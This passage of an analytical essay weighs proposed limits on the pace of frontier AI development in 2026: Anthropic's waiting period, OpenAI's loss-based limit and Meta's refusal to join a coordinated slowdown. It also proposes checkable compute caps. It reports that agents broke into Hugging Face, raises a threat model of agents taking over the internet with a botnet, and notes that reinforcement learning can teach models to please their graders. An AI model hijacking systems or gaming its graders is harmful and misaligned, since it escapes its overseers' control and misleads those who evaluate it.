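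Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further and says developers must slow down now, because AI is already speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

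His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since started working with evaluators.

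Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Such a limit could require developers to wait before using a new model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90.

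The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model equal about 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by about 2.3 days. The delay grows with the size of the improvement.

| Effect of the new model on research | Progress lost in 14 days | Progress lost in 90 days |
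| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore slows a developer most when a new model is much more capable than the last one, which is when testers most need the time. But 14 days is not enough if a problem takes a month to find.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says this freed staff for security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

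Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 would limit capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text after pretraining. The developer gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(p)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e raised to the power of the loss, so it fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

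Each developer would agree not to train a model below a given loss until it could monitor its models well enough. A developer that gets a better model out of the same chips would reach this limit sooner, so the limit accounts for gains in efficiency. Meta's promise doesn't account for them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve. But he also pointed out that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. In an example The Rupture Brief takes from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. His concern is serious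 because reinforcement learning can also teach models to please their graders.

Developers also measure loss on their own private code, which means that 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic may describe very different models.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How strict it is | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's promise | Research's share of computing power | "Significant majority" for people | Nobody named |
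| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | 14 days | Outside evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's limits | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Developers wait until their monitoring is good enough | No outside body named |
| The employees' letter | The pace of automated AI development | Asks for tools and sets no limit | Governments would develop the means |

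### Does Meta's refusal undermine the others?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Zuckerberg did not, and he rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October. Forlini describes this as a weakest-link problem, in which one developer that keeps going can cancel out everyone else's restraint.

If Meta continues at full speed, the other developers can delay progress in the best models only by as long as their original lead over Meta. Suppose they are four months ahead and slow to half speed. Meta gains half a month every month and catches up after eight months. By then, the best models have advanced by four months' worth of progress instead of eight, a delay of four months. If the others had stopped completely, Meta would have caught up after four months, and the delay would again have been four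 months.

Muse Wonder has shrunk that lead, so a slowdown without Meta might now gain a few weeks. If Meta joined, the time gained would depend on the next developer that refused, perhaps a Chinese one. Meta's agreement would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

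The calculation also assumes that Meta's pace doesn't depend on its rivals. If the leaders slowed down, Meta would have less to copy and might slow down too.

Zuckerberg says every lab can choose a safe pace by itself. Meta delayed Muse for months, Anthropic has delayed its next model, and OpenAI has paused some of its training, all without waiting for an agreement. He also expects users and the threat of lawsuits to encourage caution. Amodei agrees that developers should be liable for harm caused by carelessness, but says liability isn't enough without regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

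The best evidence against Zuckerberg's view is the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition probably explains much of the gap. A developer can be careful by itself, but if its rivals keep going, it loses more of its lead with each extra week it waits.

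In a statement quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic also argued that if one lab paused alone, it "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public discussion that is missing. This argument suits a company that would like to stay in front. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted in June that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. Anthropic's later six-week delay is some evidence that it does, but it won't convince every skeptic.

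### What would a checkable promise measure?

Meta could start by publishing the total computing power it uses, including rented chips, with separate figures for feeds and ads, personal agents, business customers, employees' own use, safety research and capability research. Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips or gigawatts would have to account for how much computation each chip does.

The most important number would be a cap on computing power for capability research. For example, Meta could promise to use no more than two gigawatts for this research in any week, however many data centers it builds. A weekly cap would prevent it from temporarily moving chips from users to a three-month training run. If Meta also reported how much of the research AI systems direct, as Anthropic has done for one week, outsiders could see whether it was using its remaining research chips to try to reach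 AI self-improvement quickly.

Computing power would still be an incomplete measure, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with it. Evaluators would also need to track what the models can do after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning. They could use the same private set of text and tasks for every developer, which would avoid incompatible loss scales.

Someone outside Meta would also have to see the records. A company could label a training experiment as a product test, and only someone who can read its job logs and question its engineers is likely to notice. Since Zuckerberg already endorses independent evaluators, he could give them access to Meta's computing records without waiting for other developers to agree.
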